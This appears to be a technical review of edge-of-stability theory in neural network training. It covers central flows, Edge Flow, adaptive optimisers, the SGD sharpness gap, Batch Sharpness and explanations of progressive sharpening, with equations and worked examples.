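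The one-direction theory also can't be applied separately to each of two unstable directions. When their eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane they span is an eigenvector of the Hessian, and the run can oscillate along any of them. Holding both eigenvalues at 2/η requires the Hessian's 2 × 2 block on that plane to have both diagonal entries equal to 2/η and a zero off-diagonal entry, which is three conditions for two eigenvalues. Holding k eigenvalues at 2/η requires k(k + 1)/2 conditions, or 21 for six eigenvalues.

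The step-by-step motion in this regime is complicated and often chaotic, so Cohen, Damian and three co-authors studied only the average path of training in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*.

### The central flow

Write the parameters as θ + d, where θ is now the average over recent steps and d is the oscillation around it, which lies in the span of the unstable eigenvectors. The gradient at θ + d is

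∇L(θ + d) = ∇L(θ) + Hd + ½∇(dᵀHd) + smaller terms

where the last gradient differentiates H and holds d fixed. Over many steps d averages to zero, so the term Hd drops out. The last term survives, and it depends on d only through the average of ddᵀ, which is the covariance matrix Σ of the oscillation. If one step counts as one unit of time, the averaged path follows

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½∇⟨H(θ), Σ⟩]

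where ⟨H, Σ⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. The extra term is a penalty on curvature in the directions of oscillation. With one unstable direction, Σ = σ²uuᵀ and ⟨H, Σ⟩ = σ²S, so the penalty becomes the familiar push along −∇S. The general form does not need ∇S, because it differentiates the entries of the Hessian, and these stay smooth when eigenvalues tie.

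The expansion does not determine Σ. Cohen, Damian and their co-authors fixed it by imposing what experiments show:

- No eigenvalue may rise above 2/η.
- The oscillation may only use eigenvectors whose eigenvalue equals 2/η.
- Σ must be a possible covariance matrix, so it cannot assign a negative variance to any direction.

These conditions have exactly one solution at each point, and finding it is a convex problem of a standard type, a semidefinite complementarity problem.

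With one unstable direction, the push ½βσ² must cancel progressive sharpening, α, whenever α is positive. This gives

σ² = 2α/β

This is δ², the square of the fixed point that Damian and colleagues found in 2022 (apart from any small component of ∇S along u, which they left out of β). If α is zero or negative, σ² is zero, and training leaves the edge of stability and follows gradient flow.

With two directions it matters that the oscillation along one can also lower the curvature along the other. Suppose gradient flow would raise two tied eigenvalues at rates 10 and 2. Let the gradients of the two curvatures have squared length 1 and dot product 0.5, and ignore the off-diagonal entry c. Freezing both eigenvalues would then require

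½(σ₁² + 0.5σ₂²) = 10

½(0.5σ₁² + σ₂²) = 2

The solution is σ₁² = 24 and σ₂² = −8, but a variance cannot be negative, so the central flow takes σ₂² = 0 and σ₁² = 20 instead. The oscillation along the first direction then lowers the second eigenvalue at a rate of 5, while gradient flow would raise it at a rate of only 2, so the second eigenvalue falls below the threshold. Eigenvalues can therefore leave the edge under the central flow as well as join it.

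Equivalently, the flow projects −∇L at each moment onto the nearest direction v that does not push any eigenvalue above 2/η. For a projection of this kind −∇L·v = ‖v‖², so the loss changes at the rate −η‖v‖². The loss therefore never rises along the flow, and it never falls faster than η‖∇L‖², the rate under gradient flow. Both statements are proved for the flow, but the claim that gradient descent stays close to the flow rests on an informal averaging argument and on experiments.

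The projection also separates two effects of the learning rate. Raising η moves the run faster along its path but shrinks the region in which the path may lie. In most of the full-batch experiments, the benefit of moving faster outweighed the effect of the smaller region.

### How well the flow predicts training

The central flow gives a prediction for the loss curve that one would see on a screen during training. The average loss of the oscillating run should be

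L(θ) + (sum of the variances in Σ)/η

With one unstable direction, the second term is δ²/η, the average of the extra loss x²/η in the coupling theorem. The first term is the loss at the averaged parameters, which is close to the loss from averaging the weights or lowering the learning rate at the end of training.

Cohen, Damian and their co-authors ran gradient descent and the flow from the same starting point on six architectures. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on a subset of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models (an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba network) on a sorting task. At several learning rates, the predicted loss curves were close to the smoothed curves of the real runs. The flow also generally stayed close to gradient descent in parameter space, as it did in the Vision Transformer run described earlier.

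The predictions of the oscillation itself are more surprising. In the Vision Transformer run at η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached 200 around step 2,900 and the next one around step 3,600. Later, with three eigenvalues at the edge, the displacement along each direction looked erratic from step to step, but its smoothed square followed the corresponding eigenvalue of Σ. This is good evidence for the averaging argument because Σ comes from derivatives of the loss along the flow and was not fitted to the run.

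The agreement has limits:

- **Large learning rates.** The error accumulates faster as η grows. At very large η gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does.
- **Loss shape.** Where the cubic expansion is poor, the flow gets Σ slightly wrong and drifts away over time. This happened more often with cross-entropy than with squared error, and the authors have no satisfactory explanation for the difference.
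- **Kinks.** Replacing a smooth activation function gradually by ReLU made the approximation steadily worse.
- **Loss spikes.** Very large spikes can knock the real run off the predicted path.

Simulating the flow also takes a lot of computation, because each step requires the top eigenvectors and the gradients of their curvatures. All these experiments therefore used small networks and small datasets.

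### Optimisers that adapt their step size

Most practitioners use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. RMSProp is Adam without momentum. It divides each component of the gradient by the square root of a running average of that component's square. *Central Flows* first treats a simplified version with a single running average ν for the whole gradient:

ν → mν + (1 − m)‖∇L‖²

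θ → θ − (η/√ν)∇L

With m = 1 this is gradient descent, and with m = 0 it is the normalised gradient descent that Arora and colleagues analysed. Training is stable while the step size η/√ν is below 2/S. Oscillation restores stability by lowering S, as before, and also by making the gradients larger, which raises ν and reduces the step size.

On average the oscillation adds S²σ² to the squared gradient. Requiring the step size to stay at 2/S gives a single possible variance:

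σ² = [mα + (1 − m)(S²/4 − ‖∇L‖²/η²)] / [½mβ + (1 − m)S²/η²]

Setting m = 1 recovers σ² = 2α/β. Setting m = 0 gives σ² = η²/4 when the gradient at the averaged point is small. The drift per step is then −(2/S)·½σ²∇S = −(η²/4)∇log S, which is the drift that Arora and colleagues proved for normalised descent near a manifold of minimisers.

At the edge of stability, the step size is 2/S whatever the learning rate η, which only sets the strength of the push towards flatter regions. To see whether the push matters, Cohen, Damian and their co-authors simulated a flow that took steps of size 2/S without it. That flow was faster at first but slower over a longer run, because it moved into sharper regions where 2/S is small. Similarly, a higher η in this optimiser slows progress early on but leads to larger steps later.

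For the full RMSProp, each parameter i has its own step size, which we can write as 1/pᵢ. The running averages usually settle to values that depend only on the current parameters. Once they have settled, the pᵢ solve an optimisation problem:

minimise Σpᵢ + (1/η²)Σgᵢ²/pᵢ, subject to stability

where gᵢ is the i-th component of the gradient at the averaged point. If the Hessian is diagonal with positive entries hᵢ, the solution is easy to find. The step size for parameter i is the smaller of 2/hᵢ and η/|gᵢ|. So each parameter takes the largest stable step, unless that would move it by more than η. RMSProp computes only gradients, and this result explains how it can nevertheless respond to curvature: the oscillation carries the information into the running averages.

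The formula for the settled step sizes is proved for the flow, but the settling of the averages is only observed. The match between the flow and RMSProp is also an observation, and it was somewhat looser than the match for gradient descent.

### Letting the oscillation lag

In the central flow, Σ responds instantly to the current parameters, so the sharpness stops rising as soon as it reaches 2/η. In Marion's Edge Flow, the half-width lags behind the sharpness, so the model also reproduces the overshoot seen in real runs.

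Edge Flow also handles several unstable directions with less computation. It keeps one direction of oscillation, which continually turns towards the current top eigenvector. If the oscillation flattens that direction until another becomes the sharpest, it turns towards the new one. Over time, a single direction can presumably replace a whole covariance matrix this way. One step of the simplest version takes about as much computation as three steps of gradient descent, and it doesn't require an eigenvalue solver or solving a convex problem.

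Marion compared Edge Flow with gradient descent on three architectures, each trained with squared error and with cross-entropy, and Edge Flow tracked gradient descent in all six cases. Marion compared it directly with the central flow only on the convolutional network with squared error and on a small fully connected network. In the convolutional network, three eigenvalues reached the threshold one after another, and the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent. This suggests that they describe the same average path and that both miss some property of the discrete steps.

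The comparison with Rod Flow, an earlier continuous model by Regis and Chewi, shows that exponential growth of the oscillation matters at the start. In Rod Flow, the oscillation grows in proportion to the squared gradient at the two ends of the jump. Before the oscillation begins, that gradient is mostly the ordinary downhill gradient, so crossing 2/η does not set off exponential growth. In Marion's test, the sharpness under Rod Flow drifted up past the threshold, as it does under gradient flow. Regis and Chewi had started their own runs well inside the edge of stability, where this problem does not arise.

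Marion derives Edge Flow informally and does not bound its error. Edge Flow inherits the assumption that the loss is not quadratic, since on a quadratic nothing would stop the half-width from growing.

### Thirteen optimisers against the predicted threshold

In all of these models, the sharpness, suitably rescaled, is at 2/η. In August 2026 Lee and Lee tested this for thirteen full-batch optimisers, with five learning rates for each, on the five-layer tanh network whose gradient descent results appeared earlier. They divided the measured sharpness by a general threshold that accounts for momentum and the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient, so that 1 means exact agreement. For heavy-ball momentum, this threshold is the one that Cohen and colleagues tested.

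| Optimiser | Measured sharpness relative to the threshold |
|---|---|
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0.95 (overall median) |
| Adam | 0.96 (overall median) |
| AdamW | 0.97 (overall median) |
| Gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic momentum | up to 1.58 |
| Gradient descent with a two-pole filter | up to 2.65 |
| AdaGrad | 1.42 to 21.07 |

Adam and heavy-ball momentum behave as the theory predicts, but AdaGrad, which divides by the accumulated squares of all past gradients, does not. Its ratio was 1.42 at η = 0.01 and 21.07 at η = 0.1. On a fixed quadratic, a ratio of 21 would multiply the displacement along the sharpest direction by about −41 at every step. The run did not diverge, so the threshold cannot describe AdaGrad's behaviour. Lee and Lee attribute the excess to steps that mostly avoid the sharpest direction and to a rescaling that changes during the run.

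They propose a different measure, the curvature along the step actually taken. For an update d, which the optimiser scales by η, it equals

1 + ΔL/(η∇L·d)

where ΔL is the change in the loss. For gradient descent this is 1 plus the relative progress that Ahn and colleagues defined. The measure came out at 1.00 for AdaGrad at its most extreme setting and at 0.98 for gradient descent. It is also much cheaper, at 5 milliseconds per step instead of 110, because it needs no eigenvalues.

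But the close agreement explains little because, as with relative progress, almost any run that oscillates while making slow progress gives a value near 1, whatever its sharpness.

The gradient descent result fits the central flow poorly, because the excess of the sharpness over 2/η grew with the learning rate. The flow also becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. Marion also found that the sharpness of gradient descent settled somewhat above 2/η once several eigenvalues had reached the edge. The flow's hard cap on sharpness is therefore a good approximation at moderate learning rates, but at high ones the sharpness can exceed the cap by more than half.

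### Noise and the logarithmic barrier

The gradient SGD uses equals the true gradient plus noise that averages to zero. This noise keeps the parameters moving along u even when the sharpness is below 2/η. Any movement along u pushes the sharpness down, so SGD should flatten the network before the sharpness reaches 2/η. Damian and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the noise turns the hard limit at 2/η into a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises gradually and becomes infinite at the limit.

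A short calculation shows where a logarithm comes from. Let σᵤ² be the variance of the noise along u. Each step takes x to (1 − ηS)x plus a random kick of variance η²σᵤ². If S stays fixed below 2/η, the average of x² settles where one step leaves it unchanged:

average of x² = ησᵤ²/[S(2 − ηS)]

The push on the parameters is −½η∇S times this average. That is the same as a gradient step on the extra loss

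(ησᵤ²/4) ln[S/(2 − ηS)]

if σᵤ² is constant. This function grows slowly while S is well below 2/η and goes to infinity as S approaches it. Mathematicians use similar barriers to replace hard constraints in optimisation. As the noise vanishes, the barrier turns back into a wall, and SGD becomes gradient descent on the constrained trajectory.

The calculation is informal. It assumes that the oscillation settles faster than the sharpness changes. This assumption fails close to the threshold, where the oscillation dies out very slowly.

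### Batch Sharpness

If the full-batch sharpness settles below 2/η, some other quantity may mark the edge for SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano proposed one in 2024 and named the phenomenon the edge of stochastic stability. Their Batch Sharpness takes a batch B, with gradient g and Hessian H computed on that batch alone, and averages

gᵀHg/‖g‖²

over batches. It is the curvature of the batch's own loss along the batch's own gradient. To second order, a step changes the batch's loss by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg, which is zero when the ratio equals 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found in experiments that this average rises to 2/η during SGD training and stays there.

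A small example shows how SGD can be at the edge of stability while the full-batch sharpness is far below 2/η. Take ten parameters and ten training examples, where example i has loss ½hθᵢ² and so depends only on parameter i. With batches of one example, the Batch Sharpness is h, and SGD becomes unstable when h exceeds 2/η. The full-batch Hessian averages over the examples, so each of its eigenvalues is h/10. SGD therefore loses stability when the full-batch sharpness is only a tenth of 2/η. Real examples overlap much more, so the difference is smaller.

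Batch Sharpness locates the edge, but Andreyev and Beneventano left open why the full-batch sharpness stops where it does.

### The stochastic sharpness gap

In April 2026, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offered an answer by adding noise to the two equations of Damian and colleagues. The equation for the oscillation becomes

x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

where ζ is the noise along u. The equation for y, the sharpness minus 2/η, keeps its average form, because the noise averages to zero.

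Now suppose the run reaches a statistical equilibrium. For y to stay constant on average, the average of x² must be δ², just as it was without noise. For x² to stay constant on average,

δ² = (1 + ηy)²δ² + η²σᵤ²

The noise adds to the oscillation at every step, so the factor (1 + ηy)² has to be below 1, which makes y negative. Dropping the small term in y² gives the gap between the sharpness and the threshold:

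2/η − S = ησᵤ²/(2δ²) = ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

At equilibrium, α and β fix the total size of the oscillation, so the noise does not make it larger. The noise supplies part of that total, and the sharpness falls until the rest of the oscillation is just enough to make up the difference.

The logarithmic barrier gives the same formula for the gap, ησᵤ²/(2δ²), when its average of x² is set equal to δ² and S is close to 2/η. The sharpness settles where the slope of the barrier cancels progressive sharpening.

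In the earlier worked example, with η = 0.02, α = 25 and β = 500,000, a noise variance of 0.025 along u would lower the average sharpness from 100 to 97.5. Quartering the batch size roughly quadruples the noise variance and therefore this reduction.

### What the theorems cover

Liao and colleagues prove two results. The first extends the coupling theorem to SGD. With high probability, SGD stays close to the constrained trajectory plus a noisy version of the predicted displacement for a number of steps of order 1/ε, with ε = η√α as before. The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions, including a single unstable direction, and also requires the total variance of the noise over all parameters to be at most of order εδ²/η². In the worked example this bound is about 0.025, up to a constant. This is restrictive because a network has noise in many directions besides u.

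The formula for the gap also assumes that α, β, u and the Hessian stay constant, that ∇S points in a direction of zero curvature, that the noisy equations settle into an equilibrium, and that x² and y are almost uncorrelated there. Nobody has proved that the equilibrium exists. The formula is therefore a theorem about an idealised model, and the step from that model to a real run is informal. The error term is of order ε²/η, or 0.5 in the worked example, and the noise limit allows gaps up to order ε/η. The formula is therefore informative only in a middle range, where the noise is strong enough to produce a visible gap and weak enough for the theorem to hold.

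Liao and colleagues checked the correlation assumption by simulating the noisy equations along a constrained path, with noise from real batches of 128 images. Over ten runs the two sides of the assumption stayed close together.

### Measuring the gap

The main experiments used the tanh network of Cohen and colleagues on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and η = 0.01, so the stability threshold 2/η was 200. The sharpness settled at 207.8 under full-batch gradient descent, 207.4 under SGD with batches of 1,000, and 190.8 under SGD with batches of 50. The gap between gradient descent and small-batch SGD was much larger for a convolutional network, where the sharpness was 202 under gradient descent and 131 with batches of 50.

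Theory predicts that the gap is inversely proportional to the batch size, an exponent of −1, but the fitted exponent was −1.27. The measured noise variance along u fell with an exponent of −1.21, so the gap was nearly proportional to the noise variance, which is the best evidence for the formula's prediction.

Other checks are weaker. At the points that SGD visits, α was often negative because the run was overshooting the threshold, and the formula makes no sense for negative α. The theory defines α on the constrained trajectory, where Liao and colleagues did not measure it, so they could test how the gap varies with batch size but not its predicted size. If α, β and the noise stayed the same, the gap would grow in proportion to η. With batches of 200 it shrank instead, from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. They suggest that the landscape is different at each learning rate, which is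 likely but leaves the formula's dependence on η untested.

The large gap in the convolutional network is outside the formula's range. There ηy is about −0.69, so (1 + ηy)² is about 0.1, but the approximation that drops the y² term gives −0.38, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The full equation still makes sense that far from the threshold, but the coupling theorem doesn't support its accuracy there.

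Liao and colleagues also say that their theory identifies Batch Sharpness as the quantity that reaches 2/η. But Batch Sharpness appears in neither of their two main theorems, and their measurements only partly support the claim. With batches of 100, Batch Sharpness was about 183, below both the threshold and the full-batch sharpness of about 200 in the same run. The case for Batch Sharpness therefore depends on the experiments of Andreyev and Beneventano.

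With cross-entropy there was no gap. The convolutional network fitted the small dataset before it reached the edge of stability, so its sharpness peaked at about 95 and then fell to about 15, regardless of batch size.

*Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) gives a rigorous result for cross-entropy in simpler models, namely linear classifiers and two-layer networks. It shows that SGD with a large learning rate can alternate between an oscillating phase and a stable one in which the expected loss falls at a controlled rate. It also proves that SGD returns to the stable phase within a fixed number of steps, and that the best iterate so far converges. Unlike the coupling theorem for SGD, this guarantee extends to the end of training, but it does not predict the sharpness at which a deep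 network settles.

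## Why sharpness rises in the first place

Self-stabilisation holds the sharpness near 2/η only if something keeps pushing it up. Damian and colleagues assume this upward push by taking α to be positive, and α is in the denominator of the formula for the sharpness gap under SGD. From July 2022 onwards, several groups tried to derive this upward push.

The Hessian of a squared loss shows where to look. Let f_i be the network's output on example i, t_i the target and e_i = f_i − t_i the residual, and let the loss be the average of e_i² over n examples. Then

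∇²L = (2/n) Σ (∇f_i∇f_iᵀ + e_i∇²f_i)

The first term measures how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters, and Cohen and colleagues found that it accounts for nearly all of the sharpness. Progressive sharpening is therefore mostly a rise in sensitivity. In a model whose outputs are linear in its parameters, ∇f_i never changes and ∇²f_i is zero, so the sharpness is constant. Networks can become more sensitive because their layers are multiplied together, so larger weights in one layer make the output respond more to a small change in another.

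Cross-entropy hides part of this rise. In binary classification, it multiplies each ∇f_i∇f_iᵀ by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Cohen and colleagues tracked the matrix without this factor, and its largest eigenvalue kept rising until the end of training, even while the sharpness was falling.

### The norm of the output layer

Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, traced the rise to the last layer. They studied binary classification with labels ±1 and squared loss. The network's output is f_i = a·h_i, where a is the weight vector of the output layer and h_i holds the features that the earlier layers compute. A change in an earlier weight affects the output only through a, so a larger ‖a‖ makes the output more sensitive to all the earlier weights. In their networks, the curvature due to the earlier weights was far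 larger than the curvature due to a itself, so the sharpness should roughly follow ‖a‖².

Under gradient flow, ‖a‖² changes at the rate −2a·∂L/∂a. Since ∂L/∂a = (2/n)Σe_ih_i and a·h_i = f_i,

d‖a‖²/dt = −(4/n) Σ e_i f_i

An output makes ‖a‖ grow when it has the right sign but falls short of its target, because e_i and f_i then have opposite signs, and makes ‖a‖ shrink when it overshoots. If every output is a fraction s of its target, the rate is 4s(1 − s), which is zero at the start, highest halfway and zero again when the fit is perfect.

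Above the stability threshold, the residual also swings back and forth along one direction in the space of outputs, with size e₁. The terms linear in e₁ cancel over a swing and its return, while the term in e₁² always shrinks ‖a‖. On average, ‖a‖ shrinks once e₁²/n exceeds roughly s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the outputs are halfway to their targets and 0.09 when they are 90% of the way. As in the equations of Damian and colleagues, a steady upward push competes with a downward push proportional to the square of the oscillation. Li and colleagues used a stricter condition, that the loss exceeds 1, which is the loss of a network that always outputs 0.

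Li and colleagues divide training into four repeating phases, which match the four stages that Damian and colleagues described two months later for a general loss. They also explain the first phase, in which sharpness rises towards 2/η. If the outputs start at zero and the eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix stay fixed, each component of the residual shrinks without changing sign. The outputs therefore fall short of their targets, and ‖a‖ and the sharpness grow. In the second phase e₁ grows geometrically, and in the third it is large enough to shrink ‖a‖. In the fourth, e₁ shrinks until the shortfall has the larger effect on ‖a‖, which then grows again.

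Li and colleagues assume that the other eigenvalues stay below 1/η, so the rest of the residual shrinks almost undisturbed throughout. This explains why the loss falls over many steps, even far from any minimum.

Li and colleagues assumed the link between ‖a‖ and the sharpness, and their measurements support it for only part of training. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, ‖a‖ and the sharpness moved in the same direction most of the time during the initial rise and the first few oscillations, in linear, fully connected and convolutional networks. Later they moved in opposite directions more often, and in some runs ‖a‖² kept increasing while the sharpness stayed near 2/η. In those runs, other layers must have offset the growth of the last layer.

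For two-layer linear networks they proved the rise without assuming this link. The proof requires the largest eigenvalue of the data's matrix of dot products to be at least twice the second. The labels must have a sizeable component along every direction of the data, and the outputs must start at zero. With λ₁ the largest eigenvalue, m the number of hidden units and d the number of inputs, the sharpness is then approximately

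(2λ₁/n)(‖a‖²/m + 1/d)

It rises at every step until the network has nearly fitted the data or the sharpness reaches about 1/η, half the threshold.

The proof also requires m to be at least of order (n/λ)², where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. This condition limits how much sharpness can rise. With the constants in the proof, ‖a‖² can grow by at most about 5%. The theorem therefore shows that sharpness rises, but not that it rises enough for an ordinary training run to reach the edge of stability.

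A second theorem covers the edge of stability. It shows that if the sharpness stays a fixed fraction below 4/η, then whenever it exceeds (2/η)(1 + ρ), it later falls below that level. The constant ρ need not be small.

### Models that are quadratic in their parameters

*Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington, October 2022) showed that sharpening does not require a neural network. It studied the simplest models beyond linear ones, whose outputs are quadratic in the parameters. In such a model ∇f_i changes as the parameters move, so the sensitivity can grow.

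Their smallest example has one residual z, two parameters p and q, and loss z²/2, with

z = ½(p² − εq²)

for some ε between 0 and 1. The curvature they track is K = p² + ε²q², the squared length of ∇z, which equals the sharpness wherever z = 0. Under gradient flow it changes at the rate −2z(p² − ε³q²). When z is negative, p has to grow to bring the residual to zero, and K rises with it, provided that p² exceeds ε³q². Take ε = 0.01 and a start at p = 1 and q = 100. Gradient flow moves p to about 9.8 and barely changes q, so K rises from 2 to about 96.

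If ε = 1, the model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one training example, the case in which Lewkowycz and colleagues found the catapult. K then changes at a rate of −4z², so gradient flow can only reduce the curvature. The curvature can rise in this model only if the two parameters respond at unequal rates.

For small ε, Agarwala and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a certain region, over a range of learning rates, ends with sharpness at most 2/η and below it by an amount proportional to ε. Their calculation gives a final value of

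(2 − ε/2)/η

To find it, they followed every second step. Let z now stand for the residual multiplied by η, and let y be the distance of ηK from the curve on which z stops changing. For small y and z, two steps change them by approximately

z: 2yz

y: −8yz² − 4εz²

While z² is much larger than ε, y settles quickly at −ε/2. The residual then shrinks by a fraction ε every two steps. With ε = 0.01, the final sharpness is 0.25% below the threshold of 2/η. This shortfall is a fixed fraction of the threshold, whereas in the four-scalar product of Zhu and colleagues that fraction shrinks as η decreases.

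The larger version has many outputs and random coefficients. At a random starting point, the largest eigenvalue's expected rate of change is zero, but its expected second derivative is positive and proportional to the variance of the initial residuals. When Agarwala and colleagues simulated models with 60 outputs and 120 parameters, larger initial residuals produced more sharpening. When the residuals were large enough for the second-order part of each step to matter, the sharpness levelled off near 2/η and the loss fell unevenly. Runs with large residuals and high initial sensitivity diverged.

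In these simulations, random quadratic models also show progressive sharpening, which counts against Cohen's later description of it as the signature of deep learning, but real networks may sharpen for a different reason. When Agarwala and colleagues replaced a network with its quadratic expansion around the starting point, the expansion matched the early curvature but did not reproduce the sharpening. An expansion made closer to the threshold reproduced the first crossing of 2/η, but not the size and timing of later oscillations. The sharpening in that network therefore depended on higher-order terms, which arise in deep networks because the layers multiply one another.

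### A weak useful input and a strong irrelevant one

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, attributed both the oscillation and the sharpening to groups of unusual training examples that pull the network in opposite directions. These examples share a strong feature, such as the background colour of an image, that does little to predict the label.

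Liu and colleagues built their two-input network on this idea, with weight b₁ on an irrelevant input of large variance λ₁ and weight b₂ on a useful one of small variance λ₂. One step changes the shared output weight a by

η[λ₂b₂(1 − ab₂) − λ₁ab₁²]

The first term is positive while the network underfits the useful input, and the second comes from oscillation in b₁. Fitting the useful input requires a larger a, which amplifies the irrelevant input. Liu and colleagues prove that the sharpness always lies between λ₁a² and 1.12λ₁a². Li and colleagues describe the same mechanism, but here the link between the output weight and the sharpness is proven.

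In the main simulation λ₁ = 100, λ₂ = 0.01 and η = 1/20, so the threshold is 40. If training starts at a = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.7, with b₁ close to zero, the sharpness is about 25. Gradient flow keeps b₂² − a² nearly constant, so it would end at a ≈ 0.94 and a sharpness of about 89. Gradient descent cannot keep a much above 0.63, where the sharpness reaches the threshold, for long. Instead b₂, which grows at every step, has to reach about 1.58 to complete the fit, so the network learns the same function with a smaller a and a larger b₂.

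In this model, the error on the weak but useful input, 1 − ab₂, shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ₂a² per step as b₂ grows. At the edge, ηa² is close to 2/λ₁, so this fraction is about 2λ₂/λ₁ and a higher learning rate does not speed up the fitting of that input. Liu and colleagues prove bounds of λ₂/λ₁ and 4λ₂/λ₁ on the fraction for a closely related error, up to the point where b₂ is halfway to its final value. The proof covers only the last part of the rise in sharpness, because every allowed start already has a sharpness of at least 1.1/η.

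### How far the sharpness would climb

The two-input model has a fixed dataset. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, calculated how the final sharpness depends on the data and the depth. Their network is linear, with D layers and one neuron per layer. They measure the difficulty of a dataset by

Q = Σ d_i²/σ_i²

where σ_i is the strength of the i-th direction in the data (a singular value of the data matrix) and d_i is the component of the labels along it. Q is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits the data in ordinary linear regression. It is large when the labels depend on weak directions.

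The network has to build a weight vector of length √Q as a product of D factors. If gradient flow starts with the factors equal in size, they stay equal, and each ends with size Q^(1/2D). The output's sensitivity to the first layer is the product of the other D − 1 factors, and the strongest data direction magnifies it. The final sharpness is therefore approximately

(σ₁²/n) · Q^((D−1)/D)

The strongest direction in the data determines the curvature per unit of weight, and the weak directions determine how much weight the network needs. The two-input model has D = 2 and Q = 1, so the formula gives 100. The starting point above was slightly unbalanced and would have ended at 89.

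The formula also accounts for an experiment by Li and colleagues. They generated 500 random inputs with the mean and covariance of CIFAR-10 images and trained a two-layer linear network on them with a very small learning rate. The network sharpened little when the labels lay along the strongest direction of the data and much more when they lay along the 400th strongest. Random labels gave about as much sharpening as real images. Li and colleagues explained this by training time, since weak directions take longer to fit and the norm has longer to grow. The formula accounts for it because labels along a weak direction make Q large.

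Yoo and colleagues computed Q for CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. It averaged 0.22 for 100 images, 1.70 for 300 and 44 for 1,000. The predicted sharpness for two layers rises from 365 with 100 images to 5,243 with 1,000. The effect of depth depends on whether Q is above 1. Going from two layers to five raises the prediction to 16,391 with 1,000 images, but lowers it to 231 with 100.

They tested these predictions on wider networks trained with gradient flow, using 50 random subsets for each setting. The correlation between predicted and measured final sharpness was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network with 2,048 units per layer, and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network trained on photographs of house numbers. The effect of depth reversed between 100 and 300 images, as predicted. These networks differed from those in the theory in width, activation and initialisation, so this is the best quantitative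 evidence for any explanation of the rise. The tests covered only fully connected networks, squared loss and small two-class datasets, and the predicted sharpness did not exactly match the measured values.

Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, proved that every minimum of a deep linear regression network has a sharpness above a bound that grows linearly with depth. Gradient flow from a small or residual initialisation ends at a minimum whose sharpness is within a constant factor of that bound. The factor depends on how unequally the data vary across directions, but not on width or depth. Image data vary very unequally, so sharpness can rise far above the bound without contradicting the theorem. Yoo and colleagues' bounds also contain a term proportional to D − 1, where D is the depth, but with 1,000 images and five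 layers it was 1.87, against 16,391 for the main term.

### Runs that soften first, and other causes

None of these formulas requires sharpness to rise from the first step. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (September 2026) compared ten optimisers on one task over a wide range of learning rates. It defines an effective learning rate as the learning rate times the total weight that the optimiser eventually gives to each gradient. When sharpness was plotted against this rate times the number of steps, the curves of different optimisers nearly coincided until the runs reached the edge. The curves fell and then rose. Their shape differed between a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small Vision Transformer.

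This is strong evidence that sharpness rises because of the model, the data and the loss, and that the optimiser mainly affects where the rise stops. At high learning rates the edge lay below the initial sharpness, so the sharpness never rose above its starting value. The experiments describe the sharpness curve without deriving it from theory.

The formula for ‖a‖² explains the initial fall. At a random start the outputs are unrelated to the targets, so e_if_i = f_i² − t_if_i is positive on average and the norm shrinks. The norm starts to grow when the outputs begin to line up with the labels. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) explains the fall and later rise this way, using the norms of all the layers. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, found both stages in a two-layer linear network trained on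 a single example. Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the fall because it assumes the network's outputs start at zero.

Whether a run sharpens overall then depends on its initialisation and how far the model must move to fit the labels. In the solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), the final sharpness depends on the labels but the initial sharpness does not, so a small initialisation or large labels cause sharpening, and a large initialisation or small labels cause flattening. The formula of Yoo and colleagues is consistent with this, since doubling the labels multiplies Q by four.

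Sharpness can also rise when the weights don't grow. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for certain starting points, the sharpness of a small network trained with logistic loss increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η. It increases because some examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, where the factor p(1 − p) is largest. This mechanism is specific to classification losses.

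Gradient noise can raise or lower sharpness. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* finds that label noise that is stronger in some directions than others makes SGD increase sharpness, even as the learning rate approaches zero. The effect disappeared when training switched to full-batch gradient descent, so it cannot explain the sharpening there. Yoo and colleagues found the opposite effect in their two-layer model, where SGD noise shifts weight from the output layer to the first layer and so lowers the final sharpness. The shift is larger for smaller batches and higher learning rates. They proved the shift for a single step, under a condition that held in their runs, but did not prove the effect on final sharpness. The formula for the SGD gap takes the upward push on sharpness as given, whereas in this model the noise weakens that push.

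### Predictions about width, depth and data

| Source | Width | Depth | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Proof needs very wide layers, where the rise is small | Proof covers two layers | More sharpening when labels lie along weak directions |
| Agarwala and colleagues | No prediction | No prediction | More with larger initial residuals |
| Liu and colleagues | One hidden unit | Two layers | Strong irrelevant input raises sharpness |
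| Yoo and colleagues | Absent from the formula | More if Q > 1, less if Q < 1 | More for harder datasets |
| Marion and Chizat | No effect on the bounds | Bounds grow linearly | Upper bound is looser for unequal directions |
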